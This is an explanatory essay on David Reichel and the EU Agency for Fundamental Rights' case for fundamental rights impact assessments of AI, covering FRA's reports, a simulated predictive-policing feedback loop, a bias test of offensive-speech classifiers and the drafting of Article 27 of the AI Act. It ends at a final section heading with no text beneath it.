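# David Reichel's case for fundamental rights impact assessments of AI

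## David Reichel, the EU rights agency and the idea of an impact assessment

David Reichel is a sociologist who heads the Data and Digital Sector of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the body in Vienna that advises the European Union on human rights. He coordinated and co-wrote the agency's main reports on artificial intelligence (AI). In those reports, FRA asks organisations to assess how an AI system could affect people's rights before they start using it, and to keep checking while they use it. This is usually called a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA. FRA was recommending such assessments by 2018, and the AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to carry one out.

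EU law already required companies and public offices to assess risky uses of personal data. FRA argues that this leaves gaps, because a system can deprive someone of a job, a benefit or a fair hearing even when all the personal data in it is accurate.

### From migration statistics to AI

Reichel came to AI from survey research. *Reichel, David*, a profile by the citizenship research network GLOBALCIT, lists a doctorate in sociology from the University of Vienna and a post starting in 2007 in the research department of the International Centre for Migration Policy Development, where he worked on migration statistics, irregular migration and discrimination against immigrants. He joined FRA in 2014 and managed its research projects on AI and on online content moderation. He has also taught quantitative methods at the University of Vienna.

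Reichel's sector now does most of FRA's work on AI, data protection and content moderation, according to the speaker notes for *From legal obligation to practice*, a panel at the CPDP conference in May 2026. The notes credit him with coordinating and co-writing *Getting the future right* (2020), *Bias in algorithms* (2022) and a report on online content moderation. FRA publishes such reports under its own name, so their arguments are the agency's, and readers who want Reichel's own words need to turn to his talks and interviews.

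Reichel gave a short talk at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway in June 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #245 Advancing Equality and Inclusion in AI* (2025). He recalled that in 2015 FRA interviewed travellers at EU border crossings about automated border gates. Most of them welcomed the gates because they felt that border guards discriminated against them and expected a machine to be neutral. "Machines are not neutral," he told the audience. The interviews recorded travellers' hopes but did not test the gates. His evidence of bias came from other systems, such as early face recognition that developers had trained on white male faces. He warned against using AI "blindly", as he had in December 2020, when he told AFP that people risked "blindly adopting new technologies" without first assessing their impact.

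### What FRA can do

The EU founded FRA in 2007 as an independent body to give EU institutions and member states "assistance and expertise" on fundamental rights. A 2022 amendment, whose recitals appear on EU Monitor, extended its remit to police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters, two areas where governments have a strong interest in AI.

FRA's staff interview officials and companies, run surveys and analyse law. The agency publishes the results together with "opinions", its term for formal advice to the EU institutions and to member states when they carry out EU law. It can choose its own themes, but its founding regulation lets it give an opinion on a draft law only if an EU institution asks for one. It cannot make or enforce law, decide individual complaints, fine anyone or rule on whether a government has broken EU law. FRA's recommendations have practical effect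 only if lawmakers write them into law or organisations choose to follow them.

### The Charter and the test for limiting a right

In the EU, fundamental rights are mainly those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has been legally binding since December 2009. People usually connect computers with two of these rights, respect for private life (Article 7) and the protection of personal data (Article 8). An office that automates its decisions can also affect non-discrimination (Article 21), equality between women and men (Article 23), good administration (Article 41) and the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial (Article 47). Depending on the office, automation may also affect rights concerning education, asylum, social security or working conditions.

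The Charter binds the EU's institutions in everything they do, but member states only when they implement EU law. It does not address companies, and most Charter rights apply to them through ordinary legislation, such as data protection law and the directives against discrimination. However, the EU's Court of Justice has let individuals rely on a few Charter articles directly against private employers.

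Most of these rights can be limited for the sake of other interests, under the conditions in Article 52. A law must provide for the limit, and the limit must leave the essence of the right intact. It must serve an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others, and it must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

Suppose a city welfare office wants software to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim. The software is necessary only if it finds fraud and if random checks or a simpler rule wouldn't work as well while intruding less on people's privacy. It is proportionate only if the money recovered justifies the burden on honest claimants flagged by mistake. The office can't judge this from the software's specifications alone. It also needs to know the error rates and what happens to people after they are flagged.

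FRA's researchers asked companies and administrations why they used AI, and almost all answered that they wanted to work faster. In his 2025 talk, Reichel called that a fair reason, but said that "efficiency as such is not enough reason to interfere" with fundamental rights. Faster decisions may well be an aim of general interest, especially for people waiting on a benefit, but naming that aim doesn't show that the interference is necessary or proportionate.

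### The assessment that data protection law already requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, took effect in May 2018. The Future of Privacy Forum (2018), a privacy think tank, counted the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) among the law's new accountability duties. Article 35 requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to carry out a DPIA before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms.

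Article 35 names some cases that always qualify. One is systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. Large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions, is another, and so is large-scale monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases. The document must contain at least:

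- a description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it concerns;
- the measures the controller plans to take against those risks.

If the risk would remain high despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this deadline by six weeks. It can even ban the processing.

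The phrase "rights and freedoms" covers more than privacy, and a careful DPIA will already consider whether the processing could lead to discrimination. So the case for another assessment cannot be that DPIAs ignore every other right. A better argument is that a DPIA is required only when personal data are processed. FRA arrived at that argument over three papers.

### From biased data to a wider set of rights

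FRA began working on AI in 2017, according to its project page, *Artificial intelligence, big data and fundamental rights*. Its first paper, *#BigData* (2018), came out in May 2018 and dealt with a single right, non-discrimination, in decisions that rely on data. A short brief, *Big data, algorithms and discrimination* (2018), followed in September. It recommended checking the quality of data, being open about data and code, bringing in experts from several disciplines, and carrying out impact assessments focused on fundamental rights. Both of the things it told assessors to look for, however, concerned discrimination: unequal treatment on legally protected grounds, and "proxies", meaning information that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. Reichel returned to proxies in 2020, when he told AFP that many people believe a system cannot discriminate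 if its data include neither gender nor ethnic origin.

The second paper, FRA's *Data quality and artificial intelligence* (2019), applies survey methodology to machine learning and distinguishes two kinds of error. A measurement error occurs when data fail to capture what they should, for instance when a bank uses income to measure creditworthiness and income turns out to be a poor guide. A representation error occurs when the data leave out part of the population that an organisation will use the system on.

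FRA's main example of representation error was data from the internet. At the start of 2018, 98% of the richest quarter of EU households had internet access, compared with 74% of the poorest quarter. Among women with little formal education, 30% never went online. FRA pointed out that collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because a bigger sample with the same gap gives the wrong result more consistently.

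FRA also cited *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 American case about software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The defendant objected that nobody had checked the software against Wisconsin's population. The state's supreme court found no violation of his rights, but required sentencing reports to disclose that the software compares defendants with a national sample.

FRA then considered other rights. The right to an effective remedy is relevant because a person who wants to challenge a decision in court needs to know how the algorithm works and how good its training data were. Public authorities also have to give reasons for their decisions, and FRA read that duty as a possible ground for disclosing which data sources were used to train the system.

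Data protection law gives little help with any of this. The GDPR requires accurate personal data, which people usually take to mean correct facts about each individual. But every record in a data set can be correct while the set as a whole leaves out the poor. An organisation can also make decisions about individuals from anonymised group statistics, such as patterns by postcode and occupation, and FRA held that someone should assess those uses too. It concluded that assessments "need to go beyond traditional data protection impact assessments". The reasoning is sound as law and as statistics, but in 2019 FRA relied on journalists and academic researchers for evidence of harm, including cases of biased hiring software, translation and face recognition. It wrote that the consequences for fundamental rights were "only just emerging". The 2020 report drew on FRA's own interviews with organisations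 using AI.

The third paper, FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019), examined cameras that compare passers-by with images in a database. Few police forces in the EU used them at the time, though several were running tests. Bad data was still part of the problem, since a poor match can lead police to stop the wrong person. But even a camera that made no mistakes would let police identify everyone at a demonstration, and some people would stay away for that reason. Better training data cannot prevent that, so an assessment has to cover a system's purpose and setting as well as its errors. FRA's advice on timing also became more practical. According to eucrim's *FRA Looks into Facial Recognition Technology*, public authorities should obtain from industry all the information they need for a fundamental rights impact assessment of the technology they aim to buy and use.

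### Two premises

In *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, a lecture in Luxembourg on 9 July of which only the slides survive, Reichel (2024) based this work on two premises. The first is that "fundamental and human rights are legal obligations". Much of the early debate about AI in Europe concerned ethics, and FRA took part in it as a member of the European Commission's expert group, which published ethics guidelines in 2019. A company can adopt such guidelines and later drop them, whereas a legal right gives the person affected a claim, and the Charter's test limits the trade-offs an organisation may make. In its data quality paper, FRA had called the human rights framework a "starting point" for evaluating new technology, with ethical discussion alongside.

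The premise is firmest for public authorities acting under EU law. For private companies, it holds only to the extent that other legislation applies the right to them. Even then, the obligation may be vague. An Estonian company cited on one of Reichel's slides told FRA that the GDPR offers principles and that "it comes down to ethical issues and interpretation". FRA wants a set procedure in large part because engineers cannot tell what to do just from knowing that something is a legal duty.

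The second premise is that debate should rest on concrete uses. According to the slides, the breadth of the field leads to "generic and abstract discussions", and there was little evidence on fundamental rights. An official in a Dutch public administration had told FRA, "There is no lawyer who can tell you the definition of AI". The Charter's test is another reason to prefer cases, since necessity and proportionality depend on a purpose. Data from an online shop's customers may be useful for predicting what they will buy but unsuitable for deciding who gets a loan. However, cases cannot show how common a problem is.

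### What a FRIA involves

Broadly, a FRIA is a documented examination of how using a system could affect people's rights and what the organisation will do about it. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für Grundrechte und Demokratie*, a Vienna talk that also survives only as slides, Reichel (2026) divided the assessment into five blocks. The organisation first describes the system and its purpose, then identifies the people and groups it could affect. For each right at stake, it considers the possible impact, takes preventive or corrective measures, and estimates how severe and how likely the remaining harm is. It then makes a final judgement on necessity and proportionality. Finally, it provides for remedy by telling people about the system and giving them a working way to complain.

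In the 2025 talk, Reichel described a shorter version. The assessor starts with the task, the purpose, the technology and the training data, then turns to privacy and rules out any processing that the law forbids. Reichel called discrimination "the big block". The assessor scans the inputs for protected characteristics and then for proxies, because deleting a gender column is sometimes not enough to prevent discrimination. Finally, the organisation makes the system transparent enough for people to challenge its decisions in court.

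"It's not that difficult to do," he said of the whole exercise. That is plausible for describing the system but much less so for looking for bias. Earlier in the same talk he had said that many companies and administrations want to do the right thing but do not know how to assess bias in practice. Some may also lack the data they need. In an interview quoted in the Luxembourg slides, a Dutch public administration pointed out that an organisation cannot tell whether it is profiling people by a sensitive characteristic unless it holds data about that characteristic. For example, an office that has never recorded its clients' ethnic origin, often out of respect for their privacy, cannot directly compare its error rates between ethnic groups.

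## The case of 2020 to 2022 for assessing all rights before and during use

By 2020, FRA had an argument for wider assessments but little evidence of what organisations did before they started using a system. It tried to gather that evidence for *Getting the future right*, published in December 2020. Interviewers spoke to 91 people who worked with AI in public administrations and private companies in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. They also spoke to 10 experts, including lawyers and staff of supervisory authorities and non-governmental organisations. FRA wrote the questions, and the consultancy Ecorys did the fieldwork. The report concentrates on the use of AI in social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising.

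### What the organisations had tested

Nearly every organisation had tested its system in some way, mostly for technical performance and data protection. One company ran a new fraud detection model alongside the old one and compared the money saved with the number of good customers affected. An employee of an Estonian company said that in testing "we looked at whether the system is profitable". Most interviewees said their organisation had carried out a DPIA.

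Other rights usually came up only when the interviewer raised them. Many interviewees then agreed that AI can discriminate, but few thought their own system could. FRA heard of no formal, in-depth test for discrimination. In some organisations, the engineers' work hardly overlapped with the lawyers'. An employee who worked on credit scoring said they would suggest how a system could be built, and the compliance manager would then tell them whether it was legal.

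These interviews can't show how common any of this was. FRA did not draw a representative sample and said it was not mapping all uses of AI in the five countries. Only about two thirds of the systems were in use, and only two interviewees came from companies that sold AI to other companies. Nobody examined the systems, so interviewees who saw no discrimination may have been wrong. The interviews were anonymous, which helped people speak freely but prevents outsiders from checking their accounts. An engineer who didn't mention a right unprompted may not have known what a colleague in the legal department had done about it.

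Still, the pattern lends some support to a legal duty to assess rights in advance. Data protection law required a prior assessment, and most organisations had done one. The law also forbade discrimination but did not require organisations to assess the risk of it beforehand, and the interviewers found very little assessment of that kind.

### FRA's proposal

In Opinion 2 of the report, FRA advised the EU legislator to "consider making mandatory" impact assessments that cover the full range of fundamental rights. The duty would have applied to companies as well as public bodies, and to any AI system, whether or not anyone thought it risky. An organisation would have had to assess the system before using it and to repeat the assessment regularly during use "where appropriate", a phrase that FRA left open. FRA's press release, *Now is the time to ensure artificial intelligence works for Europeans*,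 shortened this to assessing AI "before and during its use".

FRA also wanted organisations to work transparently and publish their results as far as possible, which the GDPR does not require for a DPIA. It said the law should oblige them to collect the information needed for a thorough assessment. In return, it said, the EU and its member states should consider offering funding, guidelines and training, especially to companies.

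The duty would cover even spam filters, and requiring a long report for each one would be unreasonable. FRA therefore wanted assessments to vary with the complexity of the technology, the level of automation and the potential harm, and to include "basic screening requirements". Chapter 5 of the report suggests starting with data protection, discrimination and the chance to challenge a decision, points that Reichel repeated in his 2025 talk. The other relevant rights depend on the setting.

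Some interviewees thought even this was unnecessary because they believed their system did not affect any rights. An employee of a Spanish company could not see how human rights mattered once data protection requirements were met. A Spanish public administration had not discussed human rights because it was following the law and assumed that no issues arose. An Estonian official argued that it made no difference whether a machine or a human made the decision.

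These interviewees may well be right about some systems. One person used machine learning to produce pension forecasts, and it is hard to see whom a national statistic would harm. But an organisation can know that its system is harmless only after someone has checked, and a screening takes little effort. The Estonian official's argument supports assessment. If a clerk's refusal of a benefit affects the right to social assistance, so does a refusal by software, and a faulty rule in software can affect thousands of claimants before anyone notices.

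### Whether a DPIA would be enough

The more serious objection is that organisations already had to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which FRA conceded "could potentially also address the broader fundamental rights implications" of an AI system. FRA gave two legal reasons for wanting a wider assessment, and the interviews suggested a practical one.

The first legal reason is that a data protection impact assessment is required only for high-risk processing of personal data, which leaves out decisions based on group statistics, a problem FRA had raised in 2019. FRA's *Bias in algorithms* (2022) gives the example of software that predicts crime by area. Such software usually works from aggregated statistics, so the EU's data protection law for the police may not apply to it. Yet it can lead police to send officers repeatedly to a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one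 ethnic minority. The gap is probably not large, since most of the people interviewed in 2020 said that their systems used personal data.

FRA's second and weaker reason was that a DPIA belongs to a specialised field, so its extension to other rights "might be limited". The experts FRA interviewed said that data protection authorities lacked staff and knowledge of AI, but they said much the same of equality bodies, which would have to help oversee a broader assessment. Data protection authorities have also dealt with discrimination. In 2020 it emerged that algorithms used by the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly labelled about 26,000 parents as having committed childcare benefit fraud. Many of the parents had an immigrant background, and the Dutch data protection authority found the processing discriminatory. But by then the tax authorities had ordered the families to repay large sums.

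The practical reason is that some organisations left the algorithm out of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In predictive policing, some DPIAs covered the underlying architecture but not the AI tool. An interviewee in financial services thought the duty applied to the data but not to the machine learning system that used it. These are mistakes about the existing law, which clearer guidance might correct. Requiring a second assessment would not obviously help, because the same people could misunderstand that requirement too.

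Together, these reasons support a duty to carry out assessments in more cases than the DPIA covers and to consider a named set of rights. They don't show that the assessment has to be a separate document from the DPIA.

### The minimum information

In chapter 5, FRA listed what an organisation should have at hand before it starts using a system:

- the purpose and context of the system, and its legal basis;
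- the harm it could do, including harm from wrong results in either direction and from the scale of automation;
- the technology, including the data used to build it and the legal basis for processing them;
- evidence of its accuracy, with false positives and false negatives counted separately and broken down by as many groups as possible;
- any standards it meets or certificates it holds.

The fourth item is the most demanding. A false positive is a wrong "yes" and a false negative is a wrong "no", and they hurt different people. When software decides on benefits, a false positive means paying someone who isn't entitled, while a false negative means someone doesn't get money they are owed.

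The breakdown by group matters because an average can hide a large difference. Suppose an office uses software to check 10,000 honest claimants for fraud, of whom 9,000 belong to the majority and 1,000 to a minority. The software wrongly flags 180 people in the majority (2%) and 100 in the minority (10%). The overall error rate is only 2.8%, but a minority claimant is five times as likely as a majority claimant to be wrongly flagged.

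Reichel gave a similar list in his 2024 Luxembourg slides. He added the predictors that most influence the result, and asked what the data leave out and which period and region they cover.

### Why one assessment is not enough

One benefits system described in the interviews shows how much a system can change after its first assessment. The organisation had lawyers, data protection specialists, accountants and experts on compensation carry out a general impact assessment, and then the department that would use the system ran its own tests. At first the system made about half of the decisions. The organisation then extended it to all negative decisions, and later to others, including all those that ended someone's payments. By the time of the interview it made about 95% of decisions, and the interviewee was confident that no risks remained.

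The organisation monitored the system as it grew, but FRA mentions no second review by the lawyers. Automating refusals and terminations raises questions about reasons and appeals that automating approvals mostly doesn't. Even an excellent assessment of the first stage could have missed these questions.

That organisation chose to change its system, but a system can also go wrong without being changed if its results shape the data it later learns from. In 2020, FRA gave such feedback loops as a reason for repeating assessments, and in 2022 it tested the idea on a simulated city.

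### The policing simulation

FRA designed the research for *Bias in algorithms*, and a group of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir carried it out. For the policing study, they invented a city and fixed the true crime rate in each district, which nobody can know in a real city. The simulation then repeated the same cycle:

1. Crimes take place in each district.
2. Some enter the police records, because a victim reports them or a patrol sees them. The researchers assumed that a police visit makes detection five times as likely.
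3. An algorithm uses the records to predict where crime will happen.
4. The police distribute their patrols according to the prediction, which affects the crimes they see in the next round.

In the first experiment, the city had two districts with equal crime, but one began with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. The researchers first used a simple rule that sent patrols out in proportion to recorded crime, and the split stayed at 20 to 80 throughout. If police find crime in proportion to the patrols they send, a fifth of the crime they record is in the first district, so the rule gives that district a fifth of the patrols again.

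The researchers then replaced the rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method. After about 40 weeks, all patrols were going to one district. They also tried naive Bayes starting from an even split of patrols, so that there was no bias to amplify. All patrols still ended up in one district, which was district 1 in five of the ten runs and district 2 in the other five. The model had magnified chance differences in the records. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400, so someone checking after the first few months could easily have found nothing wrong.

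Even without machine learning, the simple rule produced a runaway feedback loop when true crime rates differed between the districts and victims reported about a tenth of crimes or fewer. Differences in reporting could also mislead the algorithm into sending most of the patrols to the district with less crime. This could happen when true crime was nearly equal but people in one district reported it more than twice as often as people in the other.

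The second experiment had 25 areas and concentrated patrols on those with the highest predicted crime. True crime was again the same everywhere, but five areas had higher rates in the historical records. After 365 simulated days, predicted crime had risen in those five and fallen in the others. The researchers then gave the algorithm historical records that matched true crime exactly. After a year, it still overestimated crime in the worst areas. This is the strongest result for FRA's case, because a check of the data before use would have found nothing to correct.

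A police force could run a simulation like this with its own figures before it buys a system. It could also use regularisation, which limits how extreme the predictions can become and had some success in the study. Correcting the historical data alone did not seem very effective. Once the system is running, the force needs data that its patrols have not influenced. FRA suggested using crimes reported by the public, though people who distrust the police report fewer crimes.

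In the simulation, officers never question a prediction, though real officers might. The speed of the feedback loop also depends on assumptions such as the fivefold increase in detection. FRA said it was studying how feedback loops form, not evaluating real policing software. But the mechanism is plausible outside policing. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan, so it cannot use mistaken rejections to correct its credit model.

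### The offensive-speech test

The other study in *Bias in algorithms* examined software that detects offensive posts. Most companies keep theirs secret, so the researchers built their own, with three models each for English, German and Italian. The simplest classified a post only by which words it contained. The second also used word embeddings, which represent relations between words learned from other texts, and the third was adapted from a ready-made language model. For English, the researchers trained the models on more than 90,000 Twitter posts that people had labelled as offensive or harmless.

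They then gave the models invented sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Each model returned a probability, in per cent, that the sentence was offensive. These are the results for four harmless English sentences:

| Sentence | Average of three models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am Christian | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| I am Buddhist | 11 | 2 | 23 |
| I am Jewish | 33 | 5 | 86 |
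| I am Muslim | 72 | 28 | 94 |

The ranges show the lowest and highest scores that a single sentence received from the three English models only, and are not margins of error. For "I am Jewish", the two simpler models gave 9 and 5, and the most advanced one gave 86. In German, the averages for all four religions were between 18 and 23. FRA pointed out that "I am Christian" may have scored low partly because Christian is a first name.

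The full English test had over 7,300 sentences. On average, the models wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless sentences that contained terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". One reason is that these words appear so often in hateful posts that a model learns to treat the words themselves as signs of hate. The ready-made components added their own biases, so an organisation that buys a more advanced model can't assume it is fairer, and has to test it in its users' language before putting it into use.

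The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens to the post next. FRA accepted that flagging almost every post with the word "Muslim" might be tolerable if well-trained people read each one before acting. If the software deletes posts by itself, Muslims lose the ability to talk about their own religion.

The test also gives a reason to keep checking a system during use, because the error rates measured at launch go out of date as users learn to avoid detection. Some people who post hate speech already write "Juice" for "Jews" for this purpose. In the study, "Kill all Europeans" scored 73%, but adding the word "Love" at the end lowered the score to 45%, below the 50% threshold typically used to classify text as offensive.

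### Testing for bias under data protection law

A municipal official told FRA's interviewers in 2020 that the authority could not assess whether its model was fair, because data protection rules kept it from the data it needed. The official described "a huge tension surrounding the GDPR" and said the authority might do worse as a result.

The speech test is a partial answer because invented sentences are not personal data. Anyone with access to a model can replace "Muslim" with "Christian" and compare the scores. Organisations can run similar tests with fictitious job applicants or benefit claimants. The GDPR's special restrictions on sensitive data don't cover sex or age, so comparing error rates for women and men is legally easier than comparing them by ethnic origin.

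But invented cases only reveal the biases that someone thought to look for, and they can't replace data about real people. The researchers also found that their English models were more likely to wrongly flag posts that were probably in African American English. To know whether this was bias against Black authors, they would have needed to know the authors' ethnic origin.

The official had a point there. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. The two broadest exceptions are the person's explicit consent and a substantial public interest laid down in law. The GDPR does not name bias detection as an exception, and in 2022 FRA said it was unclear how far such testing was lawful. FRA wanted a clear legal basis, limited to what is strictly necessary, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation and limits on access and storage. It saw one in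 Article 10(5) of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which would have allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The official, however, worked for an authority that used such a system.

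## How the duty entered the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal put most of its duties on providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and place them on the market. It concentrated on high-risk systems. Some of these are part of products, such as medical devices, that already need outside safety checks. The others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, public benefits and policing.

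An organisation that only used such a system had much less to do. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), drafted by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, summarised the duties of users in Article 29 of the proposal. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, feed in relevant data and monitor the system. They did not have to examine how their own use of it would affect people's rights. The only assessment Article 29 mentioned was the DPIA, for which users were to draw on information from the provider.

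### Why the Commission left the duty out

The Commission had considered a FRIA and decided against it. In its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study of policy options that accompanied the proposal, the Commission noted that Canada and the United States already used such assessments and that the Council of Europe and FRA recommended them. It nevertheless called a new duty unnecessary, because users of high-risk systems "would normally be obliged" to do a DPIA, which protects a range of rights and can be interpreted broadly.

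The word "normally" leaves out systems that process no personal data, such as area-based crime prediction. The argument also relies on what a DPIA could cover, but FRA had reported four months earlier that organisations which did DPIAs rarely looked at other rights. The Commission cited that report but did not discuss this finding when it rejected the option.

The Commission also rejected a plan to give users more extensive risk management duties for systems that threaten fundamental rights. It reasoned that fundamental rights law already bound users, whereas the gaps in the law concerned producers. That is a fair reason to regulate producers, but it doesn't justify leaving users without a duty to check in advance.

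### Parliament's Article 29a

EDRi and its partners argued that a provider cannot foresee everything that depends on where and why someone uses a system. They wrote that a face recognition system could meet every technical requirement and still put people under disproportionate surveillance once a particular shopping centre installed it. They wanted every user of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment.

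Some governments were interested too. The Dutch interior ministry had developed an assessment of human rights and algorithms for public authorities. In a speech in Brussels in March 2022, the Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, said that the proposal required developers to assess certain risks and privacy law required deployers to assess privacy risks. She asked whether this was enough.

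The Council, which represents the national governments, did not take this up. The negotiating position it prepared for a ministers' meeting on 6 December 2022 contained no FRIA for users (Council of the EU, 2022). In the legal study *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) credits Parliament with introducing the duty.

Members of Parliament stressed the importance of impact assessments when two committees debated some 3,000 amendments in June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The adopted amendments, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), renamed users "deployers" and added an Article 29a.

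This article would have required a fundamental rights impact assessment from every deployer of an Annex III system, public or private, except for systems that help run critical infrastructure such as roads and water supply. The deployer would have had to check that its use complied with fundamental rights law, consider marginalised people in particular, and write a detailed plan for reducing the harms it had found. If it could not produce such a plan, it would have had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national authority.

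Article 29a would also have required deployers other than small and medium-sized companies to notify the authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected. Equality bodies, consumer agencies, data protection authorities and others would have had six weeks to respond. Public authorities would also have had to publish a summary of the results.

The objection that DPIAs made fundamental rights impact assessments redundant came up again in the negotiations between the three institutions. AWO (2023), a data rights consultancy, replied in a legal opinion that organisations could carry out the two assessments together where they overlapped. Mantelero, drawing on experience with DPIAs, answers that people who fill them in usually give little attention to rights other than data protection. When they do discuss another right, they justify their decision in data protection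 terms, which hides their reasoning about that right.

Parliament kept the duty in negotiations but lost much of its content. Mantelero writes that the Council and the Commission pressed for a narrower scope, and he calls the removal of detail a mistaken attempt to lighten the burden on deployers. The final text dropped the explicit mitigation plan, the reference to vulnerable groups, the duty to consult, and the rule that a deployer without a mitigation plan could not use the system.

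### Article 27 as adopted

The final regulation dates from 13 June 2024, and the duty is now in Article 27. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's page, reproduces the 2024 text. It covers two sets of deployers:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use any system in Annex III other than those for critical infrastructure;
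- any organisation, such as a bank or insurer, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

The Act's credit category excludes AI that detects financial fraud. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services that private organisations may provide.

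Because the duty is limited to Annex III, a public hospital does not need a FRIA for AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A provider can also conclude that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, and its deployers then do not need a FRIA under Article 27.

Suppose a city's welfare office wants software to help decide who is entitled to housing benefit. Its assessment must contain six things:

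1. the process in which it will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose (a first check of every new claim);
2. how long and how often it will use the system (daily, for two years);
3. the people and groups likely to be affected (claimants, and the families who live with them);
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information (a family wrongly refused may lose its home);
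5. how human oversight will work (a caseworker reads the file before any refusal);
6. what the office will do if the harm occurs, including its internal responsibilities and its complaint procedure.

Unlike a DPIA, this list does not include an assessment of whether the system is necessary and proportionate. The office still has to meet the Charter's test, but it could complete all six items without applying it. The sixth item covers what happens after a risk materialises, whereas Parliament had asked for a plan to reduce harm beforehand. Mantelero considers prevention implicit, because an assessment that did not influence the system's design and use could not protect the rights in the Charter. That is a reasonable reading of the purpose, but a deployer in a hurry will probably complete only the listed items.

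The office must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment. If, during use, it considers that one of the six items has changed, it must update the information. Parliament's version would have required a new assessment at that point.

The office then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and sends it a completed questionnaire. It may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed a system into use early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. The office needs no approval and does not have to wait for an answer, unlike a controller whose DPIA still shows a high risk.

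Where a data protection impact assessment already meets part of the duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment "shall complement" it. The EU expanded this wording in 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps implement the Act, must supply a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner".

### What the provider assesses

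Article 9 of the Act requires providers to run a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, including those that private employers use. The provider must identify and evaluate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, remove or reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably deal with through design, development or technical information.

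Mantelero gives an example from health screening. An AI system may work correctly and still produce more false alarms and missed cases because a clinic feeds it images from poor equipment. The provider may not know about the equipment, and redesigning the AI may not be the best remedy, since the clinic could buy a better scanner.

The deployer also depends on the provider, because it cannot assess a system it knows little about. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, write that providers are expected to share the results of their risk assessments with deployers. Mantelero finds the relevant provisions too vague and would have preferred a clear duty to disclose. Article 13 supports Mantelero's reading, because it requires instructions for use to mention known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may put rights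 at risk, but does not require the provider to hand over the assessment itself.

### How Article 27 compares with FRA's proposal

The table sets Article 27 beside Opinion 2 of FRA's 2020 report.

| | FRA's Opinion 2 (2020) | Article 27 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Any, with effort adapted to complexity and potential harm | Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Scope of rights | All fundamental rights | Fundamental rights, with no list that limits them |
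| Private sector | Covered | Public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance |
| Before use | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition | Regularly during use, where appropriate | Update if the deployer considers that something has changed |
| Publication | Results public as far as possible | Results go to the authority |
| Consultation of affected people | No specific request | Optional, according to a recital |

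FRA got a binding duty that covers all rights and applies before use, but not the general duty for companies or the regular repetition of assessments. The slow feedback loops in the 2022 policing simulation show why repetition matters. Another article of the Act requires deployers to monitor their systems, but Article 27 requires them to update the assessment only once they have noticed a change.

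Under the Act's separate registration rules, public authorities must enter a summary of the findings of their impact assessments in an EU database. Most of the database is open to the public, but police, migration and border authorities register in a closed section. Private deployers do not have to publish anything about their assessments.

Parliament had gone further than FRA on consultation. FRA reported other people's calls for participation but did not include them in its opinion. The final Act says only that deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

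The limits on the private sector leave out many employers. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is in Annex III, so the provider must manage the risks, and its instructions might warn that the software is less accurate for people who trained abroad. The chain then uses it for a warehouse where half the applicants trained abroad. As Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out, private employers that provide no public services do not have to do a FRIA, so Article 27 does not require the chain to consider what the warning means for its own applicants. It would require this of a city council that used the same software to hire clerks.

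The chain will probably need a DPIA, because ranking applicants is a form of profiling. A DPIA that covers discrimination would narrow the gap, but FRA's interviews give little reason to expect that most DPIAs will cover it.

### How much of this came from FRA

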